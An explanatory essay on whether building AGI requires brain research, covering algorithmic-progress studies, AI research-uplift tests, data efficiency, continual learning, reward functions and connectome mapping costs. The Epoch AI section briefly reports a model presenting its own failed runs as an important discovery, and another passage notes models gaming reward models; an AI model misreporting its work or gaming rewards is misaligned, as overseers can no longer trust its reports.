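An earlier estimate held that language models had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To look for the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replaced the newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold total gain over an LSTM, an older kind of network, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

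They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less computing than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the amounts of computing in use by 2023, the trend gives the early transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing computing between a larger model and more data multiplied that by 3.7. Everything else they included contributed a factor of only 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,400.

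Two changes account for most of the gain, so a single good idea can matter enormously. But the transformer would have helped far less if companies hadn't kept buying computers, and a small trial would not have revealed its full value. Relying on small models also contributed to an error in the rule for dividing up computing. The version researchers published in 2020 called for too little data, and it took larger experiments to correct it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms may do worse than current ones at small scale but better at large scale, and that nobody will discover them without a great deal of computing.

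The figure of 352 is shaky. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, while the conclusions extend to 10^23. It also notes that AI improved in the past year without much increase in the computing used for training, which better data explains more naturally than scale does.

In a later experiment, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with every combination. Moving from the oldest text to the newest reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the oldest recipe to the newest. Much of the improvement in the text came from filtering, for example by training a program to predict which web pages would make a model better.

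The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The oldest recipe Patel and Han tested was for GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so their comparison starts after the switch to transformers, the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data. Neither study covers reinforcement learning, which has supplied many of the gains of the past two years.

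Patel and Han also think that their figure of 3.7 undervalues work on models, because much of that work made it possible to use more computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of the original transformer, which could in principle read a text of any length, but long texts took up so much memory that the chips sat almost idle. A change in 2019 fixed the memory problem but made the model's answers worse, and later changes recovered most of the lost quality.

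People came up with the ideas behind all of these advances, but they learned how useful the ideas were by training models. Filtering web pages has almost nothing to do with a theory of cognition, yet it may have improved models more than six years of changes to the design of transformers did. More of this work requires chips, electricity and researchers' time, and better instruments for studying the brain wouldn't speed it up.

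### AI as the experimenter

Researchers' time is becoming less of a constraint. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR randomly assigned participants either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot tested only one task, of a kind that AI does well.

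Deciding which experiment to run next is closer to what people mean by insight. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested this on eight research problems, such as choosing the text for training a language model. An AI model or a human expert proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. A model's multiplier compared its speed with that of the best expert on the problem, so a model that took 20 hours to reach a score the expert reached in 40 had a multiplier of 2.

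They recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The best model, Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier for GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025 the best multiplier has doubled about every three months, though the quality of the final results takes a little over fourteen months to double.

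The models invented little. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known techniques. The experts' submissions contained nothing wholly new either, so the test may not require invention. The experts were better than the models at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. One of the leading models rarely repeated an experiment.

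Every problem also came with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by roughly half, although with so few problems this could be chance. They didn't test choosing which problem to work on, which is hard to grade. Anthropic has tried to grade this with a benchmark that records which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. It estimates that other researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time.

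One part of *TasteVal* comes close to measuring how far reasoning can replace experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked various models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given a description of each and the earlier results from the same run. Guessing that the score would be the same as last time gave an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Random variation between runs means no forecaster could get the error below about 0.21. The best models were about halfway between these two figures. A researcher who can predict a result doesn't need to use computing power to test it, but AI is still a long way from being able to work out the results by reasoning alone.

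### Does computing set the pace?

If AI takes over more of the research, the supply of experiments could become the main limit. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better AI improves algorithms, which produce better AI. For the loop to speed up by itself, without more people or computers, they calculate that each extra point on a standard index of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% and think it has been rising.

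They list several things that could weaken the loop: human labour, data, and computing for experiments, training and running the AI researchers. Discoveries about the brain aren't on the list, but an economic model of current methods would probably leave them out anyway. The list shows what people who study AI research expect to run short of, and it may be incomplete.

Better choice of experiments could relax the limit on computing, because a researcher with a multiplier of two gets as much from one chip as the expert gets in twice the time. When Jaffe and Sherburn add this effect to the model, the loop sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. That holds only if AI directs every experiment and no money goes to human researchers. It also assumes that results from a single chip carry over to the leading companies' enormous training runs, which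 Gundlach and colleagues' findings make doubtful. If the best ideas show their value only at large scale, even well-chosen small experiments won't reveal them. Epoch AI considers this argument suggestive but poorly supported, and thinks automated researchers might find ways around the problem.

Data could run short as well. AI might need millions of recorded examples of every job before it could do them all, and collecting those could take years or decades. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a data shortage would slow the acceleration but not stop it.

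AGI doesn't depend on the outcome of this debate, since AI could reach AGI at a steady pace, as it reached everything described above. The outcome matters more if computing stops growing. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on computing from energy, chip supply or regulation would also slow improvements in algorithms. Builders who couldn't buy more computing would then have a stronger reason to study how the brain learns on 20 watts, but they could still try cheaper options first, including better data and better-chosen experiments.

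## What brains still do better, and whether laboratory work is needed to match it

The brain's low power use, 20 watts, is the easiest of its advantages to price. Byrnes imagined a machine that uses 10,000 times as much power, or 200 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity would cost $20 an hour, which is less than many employers pay for skilled work.

Electricity is only part of the cost. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips, enough to run a large language model, draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 200-kilowatt machine would be about twenty of them. If each cost $300,000 and lasted five years, the hardware would add $137 an hour. At that price, the machine might be worth running for a lawyer's work but not for a receptionist's. Nobody has shown that AGI would need twenty servers, though. A single server draws 500 times as much power as a brain, costs about $8 an hour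 on the same assumptions, and can handle many conversations at once.

Training an AI model takes far more energy than a human brain uses while growing up. A training run that drew 100 megawatts for 100 days would use 240 million kilowatt-hours, about 76,000 times what a brain uses in its first 18 years. However, a developer can train a model once and then run any number of copies, whereas each person has to learn separately.

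AGI can therefore be useful without being as energy-efficient as a brain. Engineers also know roughly where much of the difference in energy use comes from. Chips use a lot of energy moving numbers between memory and processor, while a synapse stores its strength where it is used. Neuroscience may help engineers design better chips, but developers who can afford the electricity don't have to wait for that help.

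### Fifty million words against eleven trillion

The gap in data between children and language models is harder to dismiss. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites evidence that by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words and pieces of words. At about 1.3 tokens to a word, that is roughly 11 trillion words, or about 230,000 times as many as the child has heard.

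The gap in training data between people and AI models is only a little smaller for adults. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimated in June 2026 that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. He estimated that leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or about 50,000 to a million times as many.

Samuel Knoche, who writes about AI, had argued earlier that month that such comparisons are often unfair. People who learn to drive in thirty hours have already spent about two decades learning how the world works. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed how much this kind of knowledge helps by disguising the objects in a simple video game, so that players could no longer recognise things like ladders and spikes. When the main clues were hidden, people took more than twenty minutes to finish, up from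 under two. Similar changes mostly made little difference to an AI agent, which had never relied on those clues.

A child also takes in much more than words. Each eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres, each carrying roughly 10 bits a second, judging by recordings from guinea-pig retinas. Both eyes see much the same scene, so if the second adds only a fifth to the total, the brain receives 12 million bits a second. A child is awake for about 200 million seconds before the age of twelve, and so receives 2.4 × 10^15 bits. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, at perhaps 4 bits of information each, contains 1.6 × 10^14 bits. By this measure, the child has had fifteen times as much data as a model trained on that text.

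Patel answers that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, although they miss much of this input. A deaf person who relies on signing and reading also takes in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. This is a strong reply about sight and hearing. It doesn't show that a mind could do without bodily experience altogether, since blind and deaf people still move around and handle things, but touch and movement supply much less data than the eyes do.

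The genome is too small to hold trained connections, so Patel thinks evolution supplied something more like good settings and training signals. He also points out that models need enormous amounts of data for each additional skill, even after they have supposedly caught up with evolution. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, but AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and marking schemes, and a model may attempt each practice problem thousands of times.

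### Would a bigger model need less data?

Some of the difference may come from size. The brain has around 100 trillion synapses, and Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. Larger models do need less data, and a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022 makes it possible to estimate how much less:

error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computing between N and D to minimize error, the model-size term, A/N^0.34, is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term, B/D^0.28. An infinitely large model would have no model-size term, so it could reach the same error with a data term 1.82 times as large. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to ten and concludes that model size can't explain a gap of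 thousands or millions.

However, the formula describes the usual way of training, and researchers who limit the data have found better ones. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated passes through the text, stronger measures against memorising it, larger models, and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, about what Patel allows a person, the projected limit of this method matched a standard recipe with 5.17 times as much data. In March 2026, after a few weeks' work, qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported that a group of models with 18 billion weights in total had learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model learns from a billion.

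Changing a model's design also helps. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser, 2026) found that when data is scarce, adding weights eventually makes a model worse, because it fits its training text too closely. The researchers instead passed each word through the same transformer block many times, which adds computation but few weights. After training on 100 million words, a version with 124 million weights beat an ordinary transformer ten times its size on grammar, but did worse on the other two tests.

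All of these gains came from computer experiments. A factor of ten is small beside a factor of 230,000, but until recently AI companies had little reason to look for further gains, because using more text cost less than developing better methods.

### Training on a child's ration

Breadth accounts for part of the 230,000 figure, since a leading model learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no child does. A fairer test is to train a model on only as many words as a child encounters and examine it on something children master.

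The BabyLM Challenge, a research contest that began in 2023, does this for grammar. Its main tracks limit entrants to 10 million or 100 million words. In the most common test, a model sees 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks". It scores a point when it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would earn 50%. People score around 90%. Bazin and colleagues collected the results of the contest and related studies.

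| Test | Words of training text | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Common grammatical patterns, best model | 10 million | 81% |
| Common grammatical patterns, best model | 100 million | 86% |
| Rarer patterns that linguists use to argue for inborn grammar | 10 million | 65% |
| Forming questions | Up to 50 million | Barely above chance |

For everyday grammar, then, most of the gap disappears. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because some models read the same text ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. A third of the training text for the best model, GPT-BERT, also came from educational web pages and another third from an AI-written collection, neither of which resembles what a toddler hears.

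Models trained on 50 million words did about as badly on questions as models trained on 10 million. Training on speech addressed to children didn't consistently help either. One type of model scored the same on common grammar whether it learned from 4.3 million words of conversation with children or from the same amount of Wikipedia. Arranging the text from simple to complex didn't reliably help. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in different ways, and that these experiments can't yet refute the idea that children are born with some knowledge of grammar.

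Researchers may not need brain tissue to find out what the difference is. Linguists listen to children and test them to study how they learn to form questions, and Bazin and colleagues call for AI researchers to work more closely with linguists and cognitive scientists. Even an explanation that begins with the brain may be testable on a computer. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting* suggests that brains are vastly oversized networks that learn in very large, noisy steps. Such a network would perform poorly for most of its training and memorise little, then settle on a solution that generalises very well. The idea came from an article about why people forget their early childhood, but anyone with enough chips could test it.

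### Practising in the imagination

Brains may also need less data because they rehearse. A chess player can imagine what would follow a move without making it, and some AI systems do something similar. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system, builds a model of its environment and uses it to plan. After the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was higher than the human average.

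Despite its average score, EfficientZero V2 did very badly on some games, and it beat the human score on only 15 of them. In Private Eye, a detective game that rarely gives any reward, it had no knowledge of what a detective is supposed to do and scored 100, against about 70,000 for a person.

Knoche and Byrnes disagree about how far existing algorithms are from learning to drive as people do. Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with a few familiar additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. Byrnes doubts that any existing algorithm could learn to drive as a teenager does, even with the same experience. If one could, he argues, developers would let it spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, reading and watching videos, then give it 30 hours in a car. That would be much easier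 than what self-driving companies have done.

Knoche agrees that a few ideas are missing, but blames part of the problem on car computers being too small to run such a large model. I find Byrnes more convincing, because a company could have demonstrated the method in a data centre before trying to run it in a car. He has identified a missing algorithm, but that doesn't mean it has to come from a laboratory.

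Whether AGI needs human sample efficiency depends on how AGI is defined. ARC Prize and Bach require it. Patel himself explains why it may not matter if AGI is defined by what a system can do. A person who had to read every public program on the internet before becoming a competent programmer would never earn back the cost of the training, but a company can spread that cost over billions of uses of one model. Low sample efficiency becomes a weakness in jobs full of problems that nobody could have anticipated in training. Patel thinks software engineering is one of these jobs, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in 2026.

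Models learn quickly from the material they are given. A good model can often use unfamiliar software as soon as it has the documentation, and Astra needed fewer moves than most of the successful players in ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. By that measure, it learns at least as efficiently as people do, but this kind of learning doesn't change the model.

### Learning that doesn't last

Developers usually freeze a model's weights before releasing it, partly because training on new material can still damage old skills. A company also runs the same weights for millions of people. If the weights changed with use, it would have to store a separate copy for each customer or let one customer's conversations affect everyone else's model. Safety tests would also become less informative as the model drifted from the version the developer had tested.

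Models therefore rely on records. Anything in the context window, the text a model can consult at one time, affects its answers immediately. For longer work, agents write notes to files and read them back, and developers can use reinforcement learning to make them better at taking and using these notes. Lasting improvements come when developers train a new version.

A model that keeps notes has roughly the opposite problem to a person with amnesia. Surgeons removed much of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides in 1953. Afterwards he got better each day at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember practising. A model with notes can look up everything that happened in its practice sessions, but it gets better only if reading about them helps.

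GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in 2025, which is one measure of the gap between AI systems and brains. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that a system can retain useful lessons during a game, but those games take people about ten minutes each, and most jobs last for years. An employee who had to reread a growing file every morning could do much of the work in an office but might never develop an intuition for it.

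People disagree about how much the lack of continual learning holds AI back. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes Patel as sceptical about the pace of progress for a while, but is less worried himself. Knoche thinks that models with broad knowledge, long context windows and good notes could probably automate much of white-collar work without updating their weights. Good enough notes might even satisfy Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, which requires long-term memory but no particular mechanism.

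Researchers have built language models whose weights change during use. Knoche mentions Titans, Nested Learning and end-to-end test-time training. The last is closest to an ordinary transformer. The model keeps training as it reads a long text, by predicting each next word, and its original training prepares it to benefit from these updates. Absorbing one long text is much easier than keeping years of skills intact, but Knoche suspects a practical version of continual learning isn't far away.

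Continual learning is the brain's advantage for which a laboratory discovery seems most likely to matter. Healthy brains keep learning for decades, while AI researchers still haven't fully solved the problem of networks forgetting old skills as they learn new ones. But the theory of replay in the hippocampus was published in 1995, and newer findings about synapses have so far led to only a partial solution. A discovery about how the brain chooses which memories to replay, or which synapses to protect, might save AI researchers years. That would support the claim that neuroscience is the faster route. It is harder to argue that neuroscience is necessary while so many untried methods can be tested by training a network.

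### Judgement at work

A system could remember everything and still make poor decisions. Epoch AI tested this in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks based on its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Staff marked each result against the standards they would apply to a colleague's work, so a score of 100% would mean that they could hand the task over to AI (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The two highest-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

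Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the employee standard on any task in the next round, in November. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. However, two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

Many of the failures came from poor judgement. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important discovery about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 was asked for a chart in Epoch AI's style and given many examples, but it included so much information that readers would have struggled to see the point. The models in the November round tended to reuse existing ideas and stick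 with their first attempt. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would make it hard for them to improve by checking their own work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, makes a similar complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra. He finds it very intelligent but lacking in wisdom. He writes that it can solve extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted.

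Epoch AI's standard is demanding, and models may meet its easiest requirements first, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that 82% of the work is done. The staff have already handed over basic chart-making, which they dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try. If the October and November tasks were comparable, the best score also rose by 17 points in less than a month, and this required no discovery about the brain.

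AI must close this gap to meet any definition of AGI based on work. The gap probably exists because reinforcement learning works best when software can grade the answer, and nobody has written a program that can reliably tell whether a researcher has picked out the most important finding. If that is right, AI lacks a good training signal here, and brains may have many such signals.

### Marblestone's case for reward functions

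Adam Marblestone, who once worked on DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs the research organisation Convergent Research, argued in a December 2025 interview that AI researchers have neglected the goals that training pushes a learning system towards (Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). He treats these goals as one of four parts of such a system, along with its architecture, learning algorithm and starting weights. Researchers like mathematically simple goals, such as predicting the next token. Evolution may have produced many complicated ones, each for a particular part of the brain and stage of development, so that a child's brain gets something like a custom-made course of study.

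Marblestone adopts Byrnes's explanation of how inborn goals could apply to learned concepts, which the genome can't locate, and illustrates it with a spider. When the steering subsystem detects a small dark thing scuttling towards the body, it makes the person flinch. Part of the amygdala, a region involved in fear, learns to predict the flinch a moment before it happens. This predictor gets its information from the cortex, which has a concept of spiders, so it comes to respond to the word "spider" or to a warning that there is one on your back. Evolution specified only the flinch, but the learned prediction lets many more things trigger the fear. Shame at offending an important person might develop in the same way from crude inborn signs of status.

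Marblestone calls his view a hunch and lists several alternatives. The cortex might predict any part of its input from any other part, whereas a language model mainly predicts what comes next. The cortex might also use a learning rule unlike backpropagation. Neuroscientists don't know which of these is true, or exactly how brain areas are connected, and he says the questions are all interconnected. He doubts that clever people can settle them just by thinking, so he wants to make neuroscience "a more powerful field technologically and otherwise".

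This is a good argument for better instruments if the aim is to explain the brain. For someone building AGI, the obvious alternative is to try the candidates. When Patel asked why AI researchers couldn't train a model to predict everything from everything else, Marblestone answered, "that may be the way".

AI researchers have already found some useful rewards like this. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things correctly before scoring at all, and for years learning programs did badly at it. DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) used a simple form of curiosity, an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and became the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a widely used set. However, this reward did not let the program learn from less play. The slowest game took about 78 billion frames, which is more than forty years of continuous play.

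Developers can also build a reward from people's judgements without knowing how the hypothalamus is wired. They ask people which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict the choices, and use its predictions as the reward. Those choices reflect whatever evolution contributed to human judgement. The reward is less reliable when people judge carelessly, and a model can learn to raise its predicted score without giving better answers.

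Finding a full set of rewards by trial and error would be much harder. The only sure way to judge a set is to raise an agent with it and see how the agent turns out. Evolution did this over hundreds of millions of years of animal lives. Computers can simulate lives faster, and researchers can start with guesses from psychology, but a reward that works for a small agent may not work for a large one. The brain already contains a set that works, so the difficulty of this search is the best reason to think laboratory work could save time.

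Rewards may not be the main thing to look for. Byrnes, whose theory Marblestone relies on, seems to attribute most of the brain's advantage to an undiscovered learning algorithm. Knoche thinks the remaining ingredients will look much like existing AI algorithms.

### Findings that would decide it

Marblestone's explanation and Knoche's lead to different expectations, and some of them are testable.

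Suppose researchers trained a network only to predict everything one child sees and hears in its first five years, going through the data only once. If the network learned to form questions as well as a five-year-old, special rewards would be unnecessary for that ability. If it failed at every size but succeeded once researchers added a built-in reward for attending to faces and voices, Marblestone's case would be much stronger.

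Automated searches for reward functions would be a more direct test. If they kept finding ones that cut the data needed for training a hundredfold, and the benefit held up in larger models, builders could do without the brain's own reward functions. Marblestone would look right if years of well-funded searching produced only small gains, and a reward function copied from an animal's circuits then outperformed all those the searches had found.

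The remaining test requires a laboratory, where experimenters could measure how many distinct training signals reach an animal's cortex. Marblestone's theory predicts many, which differ between areas and switch on at different ages. If there were only a few general signals, such as reward and surprise, his explanation would fail, and the brain's advantage would have to come from its learning algorithm, size or experience. A large number would show that he is right about the brain, though engineers might still find a simpler set that works.

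## How long the brain experiments would take and what they would cost

To count the training signals that reach an animal's cortex, researchers would have to know which cells send them and where they go. The most thorough way to find out is to map the whole brain's connectome. Neuroscientists don't agree on what the laboratory work for AGI would include, so it's hard to say how long all of it might take, but brain mapping has a forty-year record of results, costs and missed deadlines.

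### From tissue to map

In the usual method, technicians fix and stain tissue from a dead brain, then cut it into sections about 40 nanometres thick, roughly a two-thousandth of the width of a hair. Electron microscopes photograph every section. Software lines up the pictures and follows each cell from one section to the next. People then find and correct the software's mistakes, a job called proofreading.

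MICrONS, the US government programme, used this method on a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, describe cutting it into 27,972 sections. A machine cut the tissue while people watched in shifts around the clock for 12 days, because losing several sections in a row would interrupt the tracing of every fibre that crossed the gap. Five microscopes then ran for about six months and produced two petabytes of images.

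Software can mistakenly split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one. Its uncorrected map of the mouse data showed more than 10,000 pairs of neurons that seemed to be strongly connected, by four or more synapses. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* reports that about 97% of those pairs were merging errors.

Proofreading is also the most expensive step. Payne (2024) estimates in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* that it makes up more than 95% of the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. Payne works at E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops new mapping methods, and adapted the cost estimates from *Scaling up connectomics*, a report by the British medical charity Wellcome. The estimates are $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing cells by machine, and $7 billion to $21 billion for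 proofreading. By those figures, proofreading makes up 86% to 95% of the total, a little less than Payne says.

### Four maps

| Map | Neurons | Synapses | Time | Labour or money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole worm, 1986 | 302 | About 5,000 | 15 years | About $5 million in 2025 dollars |
| Female fly brain, 2024 | 140,000 | 54.5 million | More than a decade | 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, 2025 | About 120,000 | 523 million | About nine years | About $100 million for the whole MICrONS programme |
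| Male fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | 166,700 | 125 million | About a decade | 44 person-years |

The worm's map was slow to make because the researchers' computer, with 64 kilobytes of memory, couldn't handle the images, so they traced the neurons on printed photographs with coloured pens. They also had to combine sections from several worms. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the map cost $16,500 per neuron, or $5 million in total.

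The 2024 map of the fly brain took 287 researchers in more than 76 laboratories, as well as volunteers from the public, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, estimates that mapping the brains of small animals such as flies currently costs about $100 per neuron, or $14 million for a fly brain. This estimate excludes most of the cost of developing the methods. An earlier map of only 25,000 fly neurons cost $40 million and took 12 years, according to Science 2.0's *Connectome Howard Hughes Medical Institute has mapped the fruit fly brain*.

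Mapping the male fly's central nervous system took 44 years of labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. *Google Scientists Unveil the Biggest, Most Detailed Map of the Fly Brain* reports that when the Janelia Research Campus began its fly project, its director, Gerry Rubin, expected tracing by hand to take 250 people two decades, or 5,000 person-years. AI tracing, much of it from Google, accounts for most of this hundredfold reduction in labour.

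Janelia was less successful at predicting dates. In January 2020, it said it was on track to map the fly's entire nervous system by 2022. The first version came out in October 2025 (Janelia, *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system*, 2025), and the journal paper followed in September 2026. The remaining work took nearly six years instead of two, even though the team was experienced and its tools were improving quickly.

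The mouse map is the least finished of the four. It covers about 1/500 of the mouse's brain, and people have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons. It still has about ten times as many synapses as the female fly's brain.

### From a fly to a mouse

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. Wellcome's 2023 report estimated that 20 electron microscopes would need five years to image them all, and that the whole project could take 17 years. With the technology of the time, proofreading alone would have needed about 100,000 person-years.

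Even that may be too low. According to Schons, proofreading a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. For 140,000 neurons that comes to 23 to 35 person-years, a range that includes the 33 the work actually took. But Schons gives 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much bigger and has many more branches. At that rate a whole mouse brain would need 1.4 million person-years, fourteen times Wellcome's figure. Nobody has proofread a large piece of mouse brain from end to end, so there is no good way yet to choose between the two estimates.

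Newer methods try to remove most of this work. In 2025 Google released PATHFINDER, a tracing program trained on thousands of corrected neurons to recognize what a real one looks like. It checks whether each proposed join between two fragments would produce plausible branches and proportions. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

E11 Bio makes neurons easier to tell apart by genetically altering them so that each produces a random combination of marker proteins, which works as a barcode. Each protein is either present or absent, so 18 proteins give 2^18, or 262,144, combinations. Each additional protein doubles that number, so 27 would give 134 million, more than the number of neurons in a mouse. Some neurons would still share a barcode by chance, but this matters only if their branches run close together. Software can also use the barcode to find a fibre again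 after losing it in a damaged section.

The barcodes depend on expansion microscopy, in which researchers soak the tissue in a material like the absorbent part of a nappy, then make it expand to up to about twenty times its original size in each direction. This makes synapses large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope, which is cheaper than an electron microscope and can show the coloured barcodes. It can also show which receptors and other molecules a synapse contains, which electron microscopes mostly can't. However, the tissue can stretch unevenly or tear, and its size can make it awkward to handle. Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024), in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*, point out that a human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long.

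| Project | Source of estimate | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse map with electron microscopes and manual proofreading | Wellcome | Up to 17 years | About $8 billion to $22 billion |
| Mouse map with barcodes and expansion | Payne | By the end of 2029 | At least 100 times less |
| Mouse map with the newer methods | Schons | About five years | $100 million to a few hundred million |
| Human map with the newer methods | Schons | Not given | About $100 billion |

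Payne was looking for partners and had tested the method on part of a mouse's hippocampus, so the 2029 date is more a target than a forecast. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is more cautious, aiming to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the equipment and methods to scan a whole one by 2033. In an article from the Simons Foundation (2021), John Ngai, who directed the NIH's brain research programme, expected that nobody could start building the map for at least five years. Those five years have now passed, and the largest projects under way cover 2% or 3% of the mouse's brain.

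### One extrapolation

The past fall in cost provides a rough check on these dates. The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2025, halving about every 5.3 years. Schons estimates that proofreading costs about $1,000 for each rodent neuron, and thinks the full cost has to fall to about $10 before a mouse map fits within a billion dollars. At the old rate, that hundredfold reduction would take 35 years, until about 2060.

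The calculation assumes that two points are enough to measure the trend, that the trend will continue, and that the cost of mapping a neuron will fall as fast for mice as it did for worms, flies and fish. It also leaves out the present cost of imaging a mouse brain, and including it would make the date later. The weakest assumption is that the trend will continue, because an 80-fold saving from PATHFINDER would equal 33 years of progress at the old rate and immediately cut the cost of proofreading to about $12.50 per neuron. A mouse map could then be possible in the early 2030s instead of 2060, depending mainly on whether software that works on small volumes of brain also works on a whole one.

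Imaging would then be the main expense. The fastest electron microscopes that Collins and colleagues considered cost $500,000 each. They calculate that $100 million would buy 200 of them, enough to image a mouse's brain in about eight months. It would be closer to a year allowing for the time such machines spend idle or under repair. A human brain has 2,400 times the volume, so the same microscopes would need nearly 1,700 years. Imaging it in ten years would take about 33,000 microscopes, costing $17 billion, and about $2 billion more for hard disks.

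Builders of AGI might not need a map of a whole brain, let alone a human one. If Marblestone is right about reward functions, the most useful parts are the hypothalamus and brainstem. Assuming these make up a fifth of a mouse's brain, or about 100 cubic millimetres, forty of the same microscopes could image them in about a year and would cost $20 million. A large foundation could easily afford this, but researchers would still have to trace the circuits in the images, correct the tracing errors, and work out what the circuits do.

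### What the worm's wiring left out

Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years, long enough to see how much such a diagram explains. In the 1980s researchers were already using it to work out which neurons make a worm back away from a touch, and they confirmed the circuit by killing individual cells with a laser.

The 1986 map of the worm's wiring has been much less successful as a guide to how signals travel through the whole animal. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because many neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no synapse with. Biologists have now matched 461 pairs of such chemicals and receptors in the worm, none of which appears in the 1986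 map.

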